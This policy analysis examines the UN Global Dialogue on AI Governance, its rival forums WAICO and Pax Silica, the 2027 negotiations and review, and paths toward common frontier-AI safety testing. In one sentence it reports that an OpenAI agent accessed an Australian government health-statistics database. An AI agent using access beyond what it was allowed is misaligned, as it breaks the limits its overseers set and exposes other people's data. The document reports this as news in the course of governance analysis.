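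Both could be right. WAICO might run few projects of its own and still get its members used to agreeing on a position before UN meetings. Developing countries already do this through the Group of 77 and China, but China has more control over an organisation it founded and hosts.

Experts at a meeting that Tanner and colleagues organised in July 2026 were more dismissive. They described WAICO as mostly for show and said it had no Western members and few African ones. The claim about African members is misleading, because 10 of the first 29 signatories were African. The experts' suggestion that China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through its diplomacy is more convincing, since anyone can download such a model without joining WAICO.

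SESEC also cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 signatories cover nearly half of the world's land and population. China accounts for a large share of the people and Russia for a large share of the land, so the figure is a poor measure of WAICO's support.

Joining WAICO does not seem to mean taking China's side. India's World, an Indian magazine on foreign affairs, notes that none of the founders is Western or closely aligned with the West. But Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD hosts, and Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica the month before it signed. A country that buys its AI from abroad has good reason to have several suppliers.

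### Pax Silica is mostly about supply chains

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths, metals used in many electronic products. Its declaration is not binding. Ten more partners, including Germany, the EU, Chile and Panama, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

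Pax Silica overlaps with the Dialogue less than WAICO does, because it deals more with who makes and ships the hardware than with how people use AI. El Salvador joined Pax Silica shortly before its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue's Geneva session, and so did Costa Rica, which had co-led the talks on the Dialogue's founding resolution. Both governments evidently saw no conflict between Pax Silica and the Dialogue.

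On 1 July the State Department invited proposals for three Pax Silica projects, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, to build a digital platform that speeds up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. Even the maximum of $150 million is only a twentieth of the target for the UN's Global Fund for AI, which has no pledges yet. The experts at the July meeting questioned what Pax Silica offers its members, since it has no public roadmap. They thought many signatories mainly wanted reassurance that they would keep access to leading American models, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

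Pax Silica and WAICO could make it harder for governments to discuss AI without taking sides. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), AI governance is acquiring "a second center of gravity", and WAICO is the first organisation proposed to anchor it. Of the forums in the table, only the Dialogue and the AI summits have included both the United States and China.

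The United States and China can also agree on some things outside the UN. In September 2026, innovation ministers from the G20, which includes both countries, issued a joint statement on emerging technologies that supported pro-innovation policy and workforce development. An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), presents the statement as the beginning of an American answer to WAICO, which is odd because China agreed to the statement too. But the statement shows that Washington will accept a joint text on technology when the group is smaller and the emphasis is on innovation.

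### Is universal membership worth the trouble?

The Center on International Cooperation thinks universal membership gives the UN an advantage over the OECD, the G7 and the AI summits, which already bring governments together. Countries meet at the UN on formally equal terms, and civil society, researchers and companies can take part in public.

Other forums already offer parts of this. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and WAICO is open to any state that wants to join. But to join WAICO, a country has to sign a treaty that China drew up, and to join Pax Silica, it has to endorse an American declaration. Any UN member can attend the Dialogue without doing either, an advantage that has grown since those two newer forums appeared.

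Universal membership is much more useful for some problems than for others. An agreement on how to test the most capable models mainly needs the few countries that build them, and waiting for the rest could delay it. A shared system for reporting AI incidents needs far more countries, because each one outside it leaves a gap in the data. If a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in Swahili, the first people to notice will probably be in Kenya or Tanzania, not in the developer's country. The same applies to scams, deepfakes and other harms that appear wherever people use AI.

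Critics reply that 193 governments can agree only on the minimum that all of them will accept. The texts on child safety partly support this. In June 2026, the G7 called for safety by design and for compatible rules to replace separate national ones. Three weeks later, the governments in Geneva converged on little more than the need to protect children.

The comparison is a bit unfair, since G7 leaders adopted a text and nobody in Geneva was negotiating one. The G7 also wanted compatible rules only "among advanced economies", so a child in Nigeria might not benefit. And small groups don't always produce more than large ones. The members of WAICO and Pax Silica have more in common than the UN's members do, but neither group has agreed on anything very specific about how to govern AI.

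### The UN competes with itself

The complaint about duplication is harder to answer. Between 6 and 10 July 2026, Geneva hosted the Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and the WSIS Forum, a yearly UN meeting on the information society. The AI for Good Global Commission also met for the first time on 8 July. The ITU had launched it a week earlier with Rwanda's president and the head of the software company Salesforce. It has about 44 members, including national leaders, heads of UN agencies and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft.

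The commission's priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, and states also want the Dialogue to help close the digital divide. A chief executive with one day to spend on the UN would probably choose a meeting of a few dozen leaders over one of 3,000 people. If so, companies may increasingly send policy staff to the Dialogue while their decision-makers attend another UN meeting.

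The Dialogue costs the UN very little, but it takes up a lot of other people's time. If 3,000 participants each spent two days in Geneva, they would use 6,000 working days, or about 26 years of work for one person. Travel and preparation would add to this. Rich countries can send different officials to each forum, but a ministry with only two AI specialists has to skip most of them and may not know in advance which ones matter.

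Holding several meetings in the same week helps with airfares but not with staffing. Merging some of them would help more, but each has its own organisers, mandate and supporters. The General Assembly renewed its backing for the WSIS Forum, for example, in December 2025, less than four months after creating the Dialogue.

### What would coordination involve?

One speaker at the July meeting described the UN's most plausible role as "conductor of an orchestra". In this role, the UN would use its relationships with existing bodies to coordinate them, and would not produce new frameworks of its own. The idea is sensible, but it only helps if somebody does several dull jobs between sessions.

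One thing the Dialogue adds is a way to keep track of who does what. The "Dialogue of Dialogues" would help more with this if each AI initiative sent a short report beforehand, in the same format, on what it had produced that year and which parts outsiders could use. A small ministry could then find an existing set of safety tests without attending six conferences.

Incident reporting would be a good place to try this. The OECD has a classification of AI incidents, and New York and California have coordinated their definitions to make their figures comparable. Governments at the Dialogue could each apply the OECD's classification to about twenty incidents from their own countries. They would soon find what it misses, such as fraud through mobile payments or errors in languages that the developer never tested. The OECD could then revise its classification, so nobody would have to write a new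 one.

Testing needs similar work. During the AI for Good summit, the Chinese institute CAICT invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. The ITU has a group working on benchmarks, and several Western governments have institutes that test models. Somebody could publish a list of which tests each organisation uses, what they measure and in which languages. The list would show where organisations are repeating each other's work and which risks nobody is testing for, though it would not settle whose tests are best.

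The UN could also list training offers in one catalogue. Its new Resource Hub covers the UN's own tools, but a country deciding where to send ten officials needs to compare Chinese, American and European courses. Each entry should include the course's cost, its language and whether it uses only one company's products.

None of this would require a new treaty, but it would require staff, which the Dialogue lacks. The UN also cannot order the OECD, the G7 or WAICO to take part. WAICO has promised to support the UN, so refusing would be awkward. The United States would probably object to anything that looked like supervision, though it has less reason to object to a catalogue.

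A more serious difficulty is that coordination could undermine the best reason for having the Dialogue. Most of the existing texts come from the OECD, the G7 and the AI summits, so just fitting them together would leave many developing countries with rules they had no part in writing. Countries outside those groups would need a way to propose changes, and the groups would have to explain any they rejected. The OECD is not obliged to do this, but it has a good reason to, because its incident data would be much better if more than a few dozen countries contributed.

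## What has to be decided in New York and at the 2027 review?

Around the New York session in May 2027, governments are supposed to agree on common understandings about the priorities for AI governance. At the 2027 review, they can decide whether the Dialogue continues and on what terms.

### The task in paragraph 8

The Geneva Co-Chairs only had to run a meeting and summarize it. Under paragraph 8 of the UN General Assembly's founding resolution, their successors must also hold talks among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance".

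The subject of the talks is "priority areas", so governments could finish with a list of topics without indicating what anyone should do about them. The result is only an "input" to the 2027 review and to further discussions, so nobody has to adopt it. The talks are for governments, and companies and civil society groups have no right to join them, but the Co-Chairs must take other stakeholders' contributions into account.

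States also did not specify the text's length or format, whether every government has to agree to it, or whether the talks come before, during or after the session. Two days in May are far too short to negotiate it, so most of the work will have to happen outside the session.

Governments could satisfy paragraph 8 by agreeing that protecting children from AI-related harm is a priority, which nearly all of them could sign now. Agreeing instead that developers should test any product children can reach, and show regulators the results, would also satisfy the paragraph and would give the 2027 review something to build on.

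### How would the talks run?

The negotiation of the founding resolution is the best guide, because it involved the same governments and much the same subject. According to the United Nations timetable, the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica held their first consultation on 17 January 2025. They went through an outline, a full draft and four revisions, and the Assembly adopted the final text just over seven months after the first meeting.

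In talks like these, delegations go through a draft paragraph by paragraph and propose changes. The chairs then look for wording that nobody will reject, often by borrowing a phrase from an earlier resolution, because governments find it awkward to object to language they have already accepted. This weakens strong sentences. For example, "developers should test" may become "developers are encouraged to test, as appropriate", which a delegation that opposed the first version does not block. When the chairs think the delegations are close to agreement, they put the text under the silence procedure.

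If the new Co-Chairs started in January 2027 and took as long as Spain and Costa Rica did, they would finish in August. Paragraph 8 doesn't rule that out, but ministers in New York would be discussing an unfinished draft. A list of priorities should take less time than a resolution that sets up two new bodies, but the United States is more hostile to the Dialogue now than it was in early 2025, which could slow the talks.

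Stakeholders may find it hard to follow any of this. Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* reports that many who contributed to the Compact saw little evidence that their input had influenced the talks between states. The Co-Chairs could avoid a repeat by publishing each draft and taking comments on it.

### What if one state objects?

One objection breaks the silence, but the Co-Chairs can then soften or delete the disputed passage and try again. States broke the silence on the Compact, and the Assembly still adopted it. A government can also dissociate itself from the parts it dislikes, as the United States did with the founding resolution.

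Reaching agreement gets harder if a government will not accept any version of the text. The Co-Chairs could publish it in their own name, but it would be little more than a second Co-Chairs' summary. Supporters could instead put it to a vote in the General Assembly, and they would probably win, as they did when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members over American opposition. But the text would not be much of a common understanding if the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, voted against it. Votes can also go badly for other reasons, as the vote on Russia's draft did in November 2026.

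A better fallback would be to record what nearly everyone accepts and state plainly where governments differ. The Geneva Co-Chairs partly did this. They wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026; IISP-AI is short for the Panel's full name). The Co-Chairs' successors have to get governments to agree on those priorities.

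### Preparations since October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's new President, Khalilur Rahman, appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Cha Ji-hoon of South Korea as Co-Chairs, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). Williams represents a Caribbean country of about 50,000 people. Cha's government wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026) lists Cha and Kenya's ambassador as co-hosts of an earlier meeting on AI at the UN.

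Williams and Cha have 199 days between their appointment and the opening, compared with 248 for the Geneva Co-Chairs, and they also have to negotiate the common understandings. As of early December, they do not appear to have published a roadmap or a list of themes.

The preparations for Geneva give some idea of what to expect. The first Co-Chairs set out their plans in the United Nations' *Global Dialogue draft theme and structures*. They later reported that the draft had been well received, according to *Advancing transregional partnerships in challenging times* by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The table shows when each step would fall if the new Co-Chairs left the same number of days before the session as the first did.

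| Step | Date in 2026 | Days before the session | Equivalent date in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Chairs ask for views on themes and structure | 18 March | 110 | 13 January |
| Written submissions close | 30 April | 67 | 25 February |
| Co-Chairs invite applications to lead discussions | 13 May | 54 | 10 March |
| Co-Chairs announce the leaders | 8 June | 28 | 5 April |
| Panel publishes its report | 1 July | 5 | 28 April |

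A scientific report that arrives five days before the session would have little influence on a text that governments have been negotiating for months. The Panel would have to publish much earlier than it did in 2026, or negotiators would have to rely on its first report and thematic briefs.

### A new Secretary-General in January

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and his successor will have four months before the New York session. Some participants at the experts' meeting that Tanner and colleagues organised in July said the leadership changes at the UN were one reason the Dialogue's path was unclear.

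Guterres's successor cannot cancel the Dialogue, because states decided to create it. But the Secretary-General controls how much staff time it gets, which matters a great deal for a forum with no budget of its own. Guterres's own projects, such as the child safety pledge and the environmental initiative, are more at risk because the founding resolution does not mention them.

The new Secretary-General may also say less about AI than Guterres, who has spent his last year in office calling for common rules, when he no longer needed support for another term. The United States and China can each veto a candidate for the post in the Security Council, so a Secretary-General who hopes for a second term has a reason not to annoy either of them.

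### AI at the September 2026 high-level week

Just before the Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats". The Center on International Cooperation reports that AI then came up in 128 of the 194 statements, whereas only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier.

That striking rise in attention is weak evidence of agreement, because President Trump's attack on a "globalist scheme" to control AI has the same weight in a count of speeches as a plea for common rules.

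The week's most specific discussions happened outside the Dialogue. France convened the Security Council's meeting on the most advanced AI and argued that these systems make dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring them within the Council's remit. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

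It helps the Co-Chairs that governments now have real incidents to discuss, and the Australian case shows that these can affect countries other than the developer's own. But the Council has 15 members and can meet within days, while the Dialogue meets once a year. If urgent questions about AI routinely go to the Council, most UN members will have no vote on them. Smaller countries therefore have a good reason to get incidents included in the common understandings.

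### A roadmap with six annexes

Before the first session, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposed the most ambitious plan for the second. Its "Global AI Governance Roadmap" is a single framework with six annexes for governments to negotiate over the first two sessions. The annexes cover managing AI's risks, distributing its rewards and aligning countries' rules.

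| Proposed annex | What it would contain | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of frontier systems | Common tests, risk categories and thresholds for disclosure | Few countries can run such tests |
| Information integrity | Expectations on authentic content, elections and online platforms | Governments disagree about free speech |
| Access to infrastructure | Shared computing power, datasets in many languages, a voluntary fund | No donors so far |
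| AI in public administration | Minimum standards for the systems governments buy and use | Some governments would resist audits |
| Interoperability | Basic documentation and templates for recognising each other's rules | Somebody has to keep it up to date |
| Institutions | A map of existing bodies and three ways to coordinate them | Rival views of who should lead |

Camelli and de Mooij argue that work on climate change, migration and pandemics advanced only after governments combined scattered initiatives into one framework. The climate comparison only partly supports their case, because the climate talks rest on a treaty and have a permanent secretariat, and the Dialogue has neither. They also describe the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format", so the paragraph 8 talks are the only obvious place to negotiate any annexes.

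The schedule has also slipped. Half of the two-session plan has passed without a negotiated text, and producing six annexes in five months is not realistic. The options paper on institutions is the annex most worth saving. Officials could draft it without waiting for governments to agree, and governments will need something like it at the 2027 review, when they consider the Dialogue's purpose.

### Can the Panel's findings help to choose the themes?

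In November the Center on International Cooperation suggested that the new Co-Chairs use the Panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" for the consultations and the structure of the session. This could make the agenda somewhat less political, because a government would have to explain why it wanted to leave out a subject when the Panel had documented the harm.

The Panel can estimate how many children appear in sexualised deepfakes and how few countries have large computing centres. But such evidence cannot determine which problem governments should deal with first, and the Panel's mandate bars it from advising them on that choice.

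Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, who led the safety discussion in Geneva, want a formal channel from the Panel into the negotiations before May. They complain that scientists and diplomats work separately, with no structured way to talk to each other. That is slightly overstated, because the Panel's co-chairs can already hear governments' views in the General Assembly up to twice a year. One of those meetings could be held without a new mandate in January or February, when the Co-Chairs will probably be writing their first draft.

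### Would children be a good first subject?

UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026) describes children's rights as a prominent issue in Geneva and quotes Guterres as saying that "no child should be a guinea pig for unregulated AI". UN News reports that a new coalition on children's rights and AI also launched there, with a founding declaration that covers AI's risks and its benefits for education and creativity.

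Negotiators could build on the Convention on the Rights of the Child, to which every UN member except the United States is a party. The committee that monitors it has published guidance on how the convention applies online. The United States has accepted similar aims through the G7.

Governments have to decide how far to go in protecting children. Before the Geneva session, more than 120 organisations and experts asked them to ban manipulative practices and to require proof, before sale, that AI systems likely to affect children are safe, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Leaders recommit to protecting children's rights at first UN AI Summit*. This goes further than Guterres's voluntary pledge because companies would have to satisfy a regulator. The Trump administration is unlikely to accept such requirements in a UN text. Other governments may worry about age checks, which can require adults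 to identify themselves too.

A realistic text would probably fall between the two. Governments could agree to cooperate against AI-generated sexual images of children, to share the results of safety tests designed for children, and to report in 2028 on what they had done. The reports would be the most useful of these, because they would let outsiders check whether the text had changed anything.

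A proposal by legal scholars on EJIL: Talk! starts with universal access to AI instead, but that depends on money donors have not offered. Protecting children mostly requires governments to regulate companies in their own markets, which they can do without outside funding.

If governments cannot agree on anything specific, a few could go ahead together. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora propose cross-border "regulatory sandboxes", in which regulators from several countries supervise trials of the same product and publish what they learn. Financial regulators already run joint tests of this kind.

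### Does the Dialogue end in 2027?

The founding resolution can be read either way on whether the Dialogue continues after 2027. In paragraph 5, states decided to hold it "annually" and gave no end date, but in paragraph 6 they named host events only for 2026 and 2027. In paragraph 12, they wrote that the continuation of the terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon" at the 2027 review.

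On one reading, the Dialogue lapses unless the Assembly renews it, because if it continued by default, the Assembly would have little to decide under paragraph 12. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues organised took this view, saying that the Dialogue had a mandate to convene "only once more".

On the other reading, the Dialogue continues until the Assembly stops it. "May" allows a decision without requiring one, and the word "initially" in paragraph 6 implies that states expected later sessions. The United Nations FAQ also describes the Dialogue as "a recurring annual mechanism, not a one-time event", but UN officials wrote the FAQ and have an interest in that reading.

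The second reading fits the rest of the text better. Paragraph 12 also covers the Panel, whose members the Assembly has appointed until February 2029. If both bodies lapsed without a new decision, those terms would outlast the Panel by more than a year. The Panel must also present its annual report at the Dialogue, which it could not do if the Dialogue ended.

The two readings lead to different results only if the Assembly takes no decision. Supporters would be unwise to rely on inaction, because even under the second reading nobody has chosen a host event for 2028. They could probably win a vote to renew the Dialogue. Given the UN's budget cuts, a weak renewal is more likely than abolition. Governments short of staff might prefer to hold the Dialogue every two years or merge it with another forum. Governments could also use the 2027 review to strengthen it, for example by giving it a small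 permanent staff or the right to put questions to the Panel.

States assigned the high-level review of the Compact to the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, and the Center on International Cooperation gives September as the date. Tanner and colleagues instead write that the review coincides with the New York session, which would put the review in May 2027. A September review would give the Co-Chairs about four months after the New York session to finish the common understandings.

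The General Assembly's eighty-second session runs until September 2028, so the Assembly could put off its decision until summer 2028. The organisers in Geneva would then have to book a hall and invite ministers for the Dialogue's next session before they knew whether it still had a mandate.

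## Could it lead to common safety rules for the most advanced AI?

The Dialogue could help produce common safety rules for frontier AI systems, but it cannot make them. Other bodies would have to write and adopt any binding rule, which would not take effect until about 2031 even if they moved as fast as the climate talks of the early 1990s. Governments are more likely to end up with similar rules through regulators copying each other's definitions and tests.

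In Geneva, Guterres called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and "common methods to evaluate and verify risks". A baseline is a minimum that every developer must meet. With a common method, two laboratories that test the same model for the same danger should get roughly the same result. Guterres did not say who should write the baselines or by when.

### From a speech to a rule

Suppose governments wanted a rule that an independent laboratory must test each frontier system before release for its ability to help criminals carry out a major cyberattack, and that the company may not release the system if the result is above an agreed threshold. A Panel member from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, suggested something close to this in Geneva, according to the United Nations transcript of the cluster on safe and trustworthy AI.

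The table shows what would have to happen. The dates from 2029 onwards assume that negotiators match the pace of the climate talks.

| Step | Who decides | Earliest date | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the test works | The Panel's members | Spring 2027 | Developers withhold data, or the test proves unreliable |
| A common understanding that testing is a priority | Governments, in talks led by the Co-Chairs | May 2027 | One determined government |
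| A decision at the 2027 review to go further | The General Assembly | September 2027 | States renew the Dialogue unchanged, or postpone the decision |
| A mandate to negotiate | The General Assembly, in a new resolution | Late 2027 | Lack of money, or a boycott by major powers |
| An agreed text | The governments that take part | 2029 | Disputes over which systems to cover and who tests them |
| Ratification, or adoption by regulators | Each country | 2031 | Legislatures refuse, including the US Senate |
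| Verification | National authorities or a new international body | After 2031 | Few countries can run the tests |

The evidence is hard to get. The CSIRO researcher said benchmark scores are not enough to assess AI agents, because customers can give the same agent different tools, data and safeguards. A laboratory that tested only the model could miss what the agent can do inside a company's network.

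Celeste Saulo, who heads the World Meteorological Organization, described how forecasters deal with a similar problem by checking each forecast against the weather that followed. Governments could check safety tests the same way, by looking at whether models that passed a cyber test were later used in serious attacks. That would require good incident reports, which most countries don't collect.

Getting a mandate to negotiate is probably the biggest step. The common understandings are only an input to the 2027 review, so the UN General Assembly would need to pass another resolution setting up a negotiating committee with a subject and a deadline. A majority could pass it over American objections, but could not make the United States take part.

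Negotiators would then have to decide which systems count as frontier. If they set a threshold for the computing power used in training, a developer with more efficient methods could build a dangerous model that falls below it. If they defined frontier systems by ability instead, someone would have to test each model to find out whether the rule applied. They would also have to decide who sees the test results, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker.

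A treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate would have to agree. Regulators could avoid this problem by adopting the test under existing laws, without waiting for the New York meeting or the 2027 review.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes a verification scheme in which developers prove to their own national authorities that their systems will not cross certain red lines. An international body could set standards for how those authorities enforce the requirement, and countries could refuse market access to those that don't comply. The plan depends on authorities being able to judge developers' evidence. Pakistan's delegate told the Geneva cluster that "a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess" and that the ability to test AI is concentrated where companies build it.

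If each of the seven steps had an 80% chance of success, the chance of all seven succeeding would be about 21%. For some steps, 80% seems too high, because the Center on International Cooperation observes that governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them. But the steps are not independent. A serious accident could make governments more willing to cooperate at every step, and an American refusal in New York would probably carry over to all the later ones.

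### What participants proposed in Geneva

Only a few speakers in the safety cluster asked for binding international rules. Bangladesh's delegate wanted to combine "binding legal obligations" with ethical standards. A speaker for the Mexican Society for Artificial Intelligence called for a new international instrument with mandatory minimum standards for every country.

Leonardo Cervera Navas, from the authority that supervises AI in the EU's own institutions, compared AI with civil aviation. He said flying is risky but works extremely well because the same safety rules apply in Kabul and New York.

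Aviation is a useful comparison. Under a 1944 treaty, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization can update detailed safety standards without asking countries to ratify a new treaty. A government that cannot meet a standard has to tell the organisation how its practice differs. This keeps the rules reasonably current, but countries had to agree on the treaty first and pay for a permanent staff. They can also refuse to let an unsafe aircraft land, which is much easier than keeping out an AI model that people can download.

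More governments warned against uniform rules. Brazil's delegate said making different approaches compatible should not restrict a country's right to choose its own. Pakistan's delegate did not want the rules of a few countries to become binding on many others. Australia's said a one-size-fits-all approach would not work.

An adviser from the United Arab Emirates feared that a single standard would produce a "lowest common denominator". But she also said that companies want more consistent rules, because the same model can count as high-risk in one country, face light regulation in another and need a government filing in a third. She proposed that countries make only the most important parts of their rules compatible.

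Common measurement had more support. Latvia's delegate asked for shared evaluation methods, and France's said governments must jointly address the independent evaluation of models before release. Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, suggested that safety standards become stricter as agents become more autonomous, as they do for self-driving cars.

Guterres's common methods therefore look easier to achieve than his common baselines. France and Brazil could use the same cyber test and each still set its own threshold for release. A developer would save money by running one test instead of two.

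### The climate treaty and the Internet Governance Forum

Supporters of the Dialogue can point to the climate talks as a precedent for turning scientific findings into international law. In 1988, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created the IPCC. The panel published its first assessment in 1990, and that December the General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a treaty. Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992, and it took effect in March 1994.

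Sceptics can point to the Internet Governance Forum. Governments agreed to create it at a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, and it has met every year since 2006. Companies, engineers and campaigners take part alongside governments. States gave the forum no power to negotiate rules, and after 20 years it has produced none. Engineers continued to write technical standards elsewhere, and governments passed their own laws on privacy and online content.

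| | Climate talks | Internet Governance Forum | The Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Since 1988 | None | Since 2026 |
| Power to negotiate | A treaty, from December 1990 | None | Common understandings only, around the 2027 session |
| Who takes part | Governments negotiate, others observe | Governments and stakeholders | Governments and stakeholders, but only governments in the 2027 talks |
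| Result | A treaty in 1992 | No rules in 20 years | A Co-Chairs' summary so far |

At present the Dialogue looks much more like the Internet Governance Forum. Both are annual, open to a wide range of participants and limited to discussion. They are similar because governments removed most of the negotiating tasks from the early drafts of the Dialogue's founding resolution. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that governments still make the decisive choices about non-binding AI commitments, even in forums where companies and civil society appear to have a similar role. If he is right, better discussions will not lead the Dialogue to make rules unless governments want it to.

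Unlike the internet forum, the Dialogue has the Panel and the talks in 2027. But the IPCC's first report did not lead to a climate treaty on its own. Four months after it came out, the General Assembly gave negotiators a mandate, with the Rio summit of June 1992 as their deadline. The 2027 review is the next obvious chance for a similar decision on AI.

The United States also took part in the climate negotiations and ratified the treaty in October 1992. But the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) refers to "the rejection of global governance". This may be the most important difference between the climate and AI cases.

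The climate precedent is also less encouraging than its speed suggests. Governments could agree quickly in 1992 partly because the treaty contained no binding cuts in emissions. It required countries to report their emissions and adopt policies to limit them. Governments added binding targets for richer countries in 1997, but those took effect only in 2005, the United States never ratified them, and global emissions kept rising.

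A similar treaty on AI might require developers to report their safety tests but leave them free to release what they like. That would still be useful, because governments could see which developers test the least. But it would fall well short of the standards "worthy of global trust" that Guterres asked for.

### Is a yearly meeting too slow?

If the Assembly gave negotiators a mandate in December 2027 and they matched the pace of the climate talks, they would finish in May 2029 and the treaty would take effect in March 2031. If the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete kept doubling at the rates the Panel reported, those tasks would become 60 to 360 times as long while governments negotiated and ratified the treaty.

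Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but a treaty that listed particular tests would probably be out of date before it took effect. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that recorded AI incidents also rose, from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD database that relies on news reports, so some of the rise may reflect more coverage of AI.

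The objection is strong against a treaty full of technical detail but weaker against an arrangement like the one for aviation, in which governments agree once on who updates the tests and that developers must take them. Specialists could then change a test within weeks. The Dialogue's two days a year would be enough time to review the specialists' work but not to do it.

Governments can also move much faster after a disaster. Five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 26 April 1986, they adopted a convention that requires countries to notify others of accidents whose effects may cross borders. The subject was narrow, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the staff and expertise to organise the talks. No UN body plays that role for frontier AI, and the Dialogue would be poorly placed to take it on at short notice.

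A study led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, proposes a UN-centred framework for AI safety. Experts from Alibaba and Tencent contributed to the study. This does not commit either company to anything, but it suggests that some people at Chinese developers are willing to discuss such a framework before an accident forces them to.

### Can frontier developers ignore it?

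Governments can ignore the Dialogue because nothing it produces binds them. A treaty also would not bind the United States or China unless they ratified it, and those two governments have direct authority over most frontier developers.

Developers cannot easily ignore the countries where they sell. If the EU, India, Brazil and Japan all required the same cyber test before sale, an American company would have to take it or give up a very large number of customers. Companies might even support a shared test if they expected to face some kind of test anyway.

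This approach has limits. Companies can delay products in strict markets, and people can still download open models from abroad. The US government might also retaliate on behalf of its companies. But the approach gives countries that build no frontier systems a more useful role at the Dialogue than appealing to the two countries that build most of them.

Washington and Beijing may also accept narrow measures that they would reject as part of a global regime. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues that countries almost always start with practical steps to reduce risk, as in civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance. For frontier AI, it lists a shared account of the worst risks, a threshold based on computing power, testing before deployment and incident reporting.

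These measures could work across countries with very different laws. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues organised were similarly interested in cooperation on specific problems, such as how the United States and China should respond to an incident with an open-weight model. They were sceptical that the UN would achieve much without such cooperation.

### The gap left by military uses

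States limited the Dialogue to civilian AI, so a rule from it would probably not cover a version of a model that a developer supplied to an army. The developer could apply strict limits to the public version and much looser ones to the military version.

American policy makes this a practical problem. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 President Trump, in an order on AI in national security, directed the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products. A developer that applied the same safety limits to every customer could therefore lose government business.

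The exclusion may also deprive the Dialogue of useful evidence. In May, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. Developers may give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testing these versions reveals much more about what a model can do for people who want to misuse it. But these are national security tests, so the government has reasons to keep some of the results secret.

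A civilian rule would still be worth having because criminals can use commercial models, and a test before release could detect dangerous abilities no matter who the customer is. If states removed the exclusion, the Dialogue would also probably lose some of the support that allowed them to adopt the founding resolution without a vote.

### Tests that spread without a treaty

There are ways to influence developers besides regulation. The moderator of an event covered by the Global Network Initiative said that norms, standards and meetings like the Dialogue can provide direction "while regulation follows".

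Some technical standards spread quickly. In Geneva, the head of an AI company said the Model Context Protocol, a shared way of connecting AI systems to other software, had gone from an announcement to the global standard in about 18 months without any government requiring it.

The protocol in his example spread because it saved developers work, whereas a safety test takes time and may delay a release. He admitted that the protocol's designers had not included the right system for checking whether an AI agent has permission to act, and had to add one later. Developers may well adopt a shared standard quickly but leave the safety features until afterwards, unless customers or regulators insist on them.

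Governments have also started to share tests. The CSIRO researcher described an exercise in which several national AI safety institutes used the same method to test language models, each in different languages, and compared the results. No country could have produced as much evidence alone. The United Kingdom chairs a network for this sort of work, and the Dialogue could help countries without an institute contribute tests in their own languages.

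Lawmakers can adopt definitions from scientific reports. Participants in the July meeting said that Chinese AI law uses the International AI Safety Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk). They spoke anonymously, and Tanner and colleagues do not name the laws, so the claim is hard to check. If the claim is correct, it shows how the Panel might influence national law without a treaty.

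### American measures could come first

While the UN prepares for New York, American states, federal agencies and companies are setting up their own checks on frontier systems.

| Measure | What it involves | Is it binding? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Yes | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
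| CAISI agreements | Government evaluation of models before release | No | Signed with five developers since 2024 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days of government access before release | No | Signed in June 2026 |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No | Six companies signed in September 2026 |

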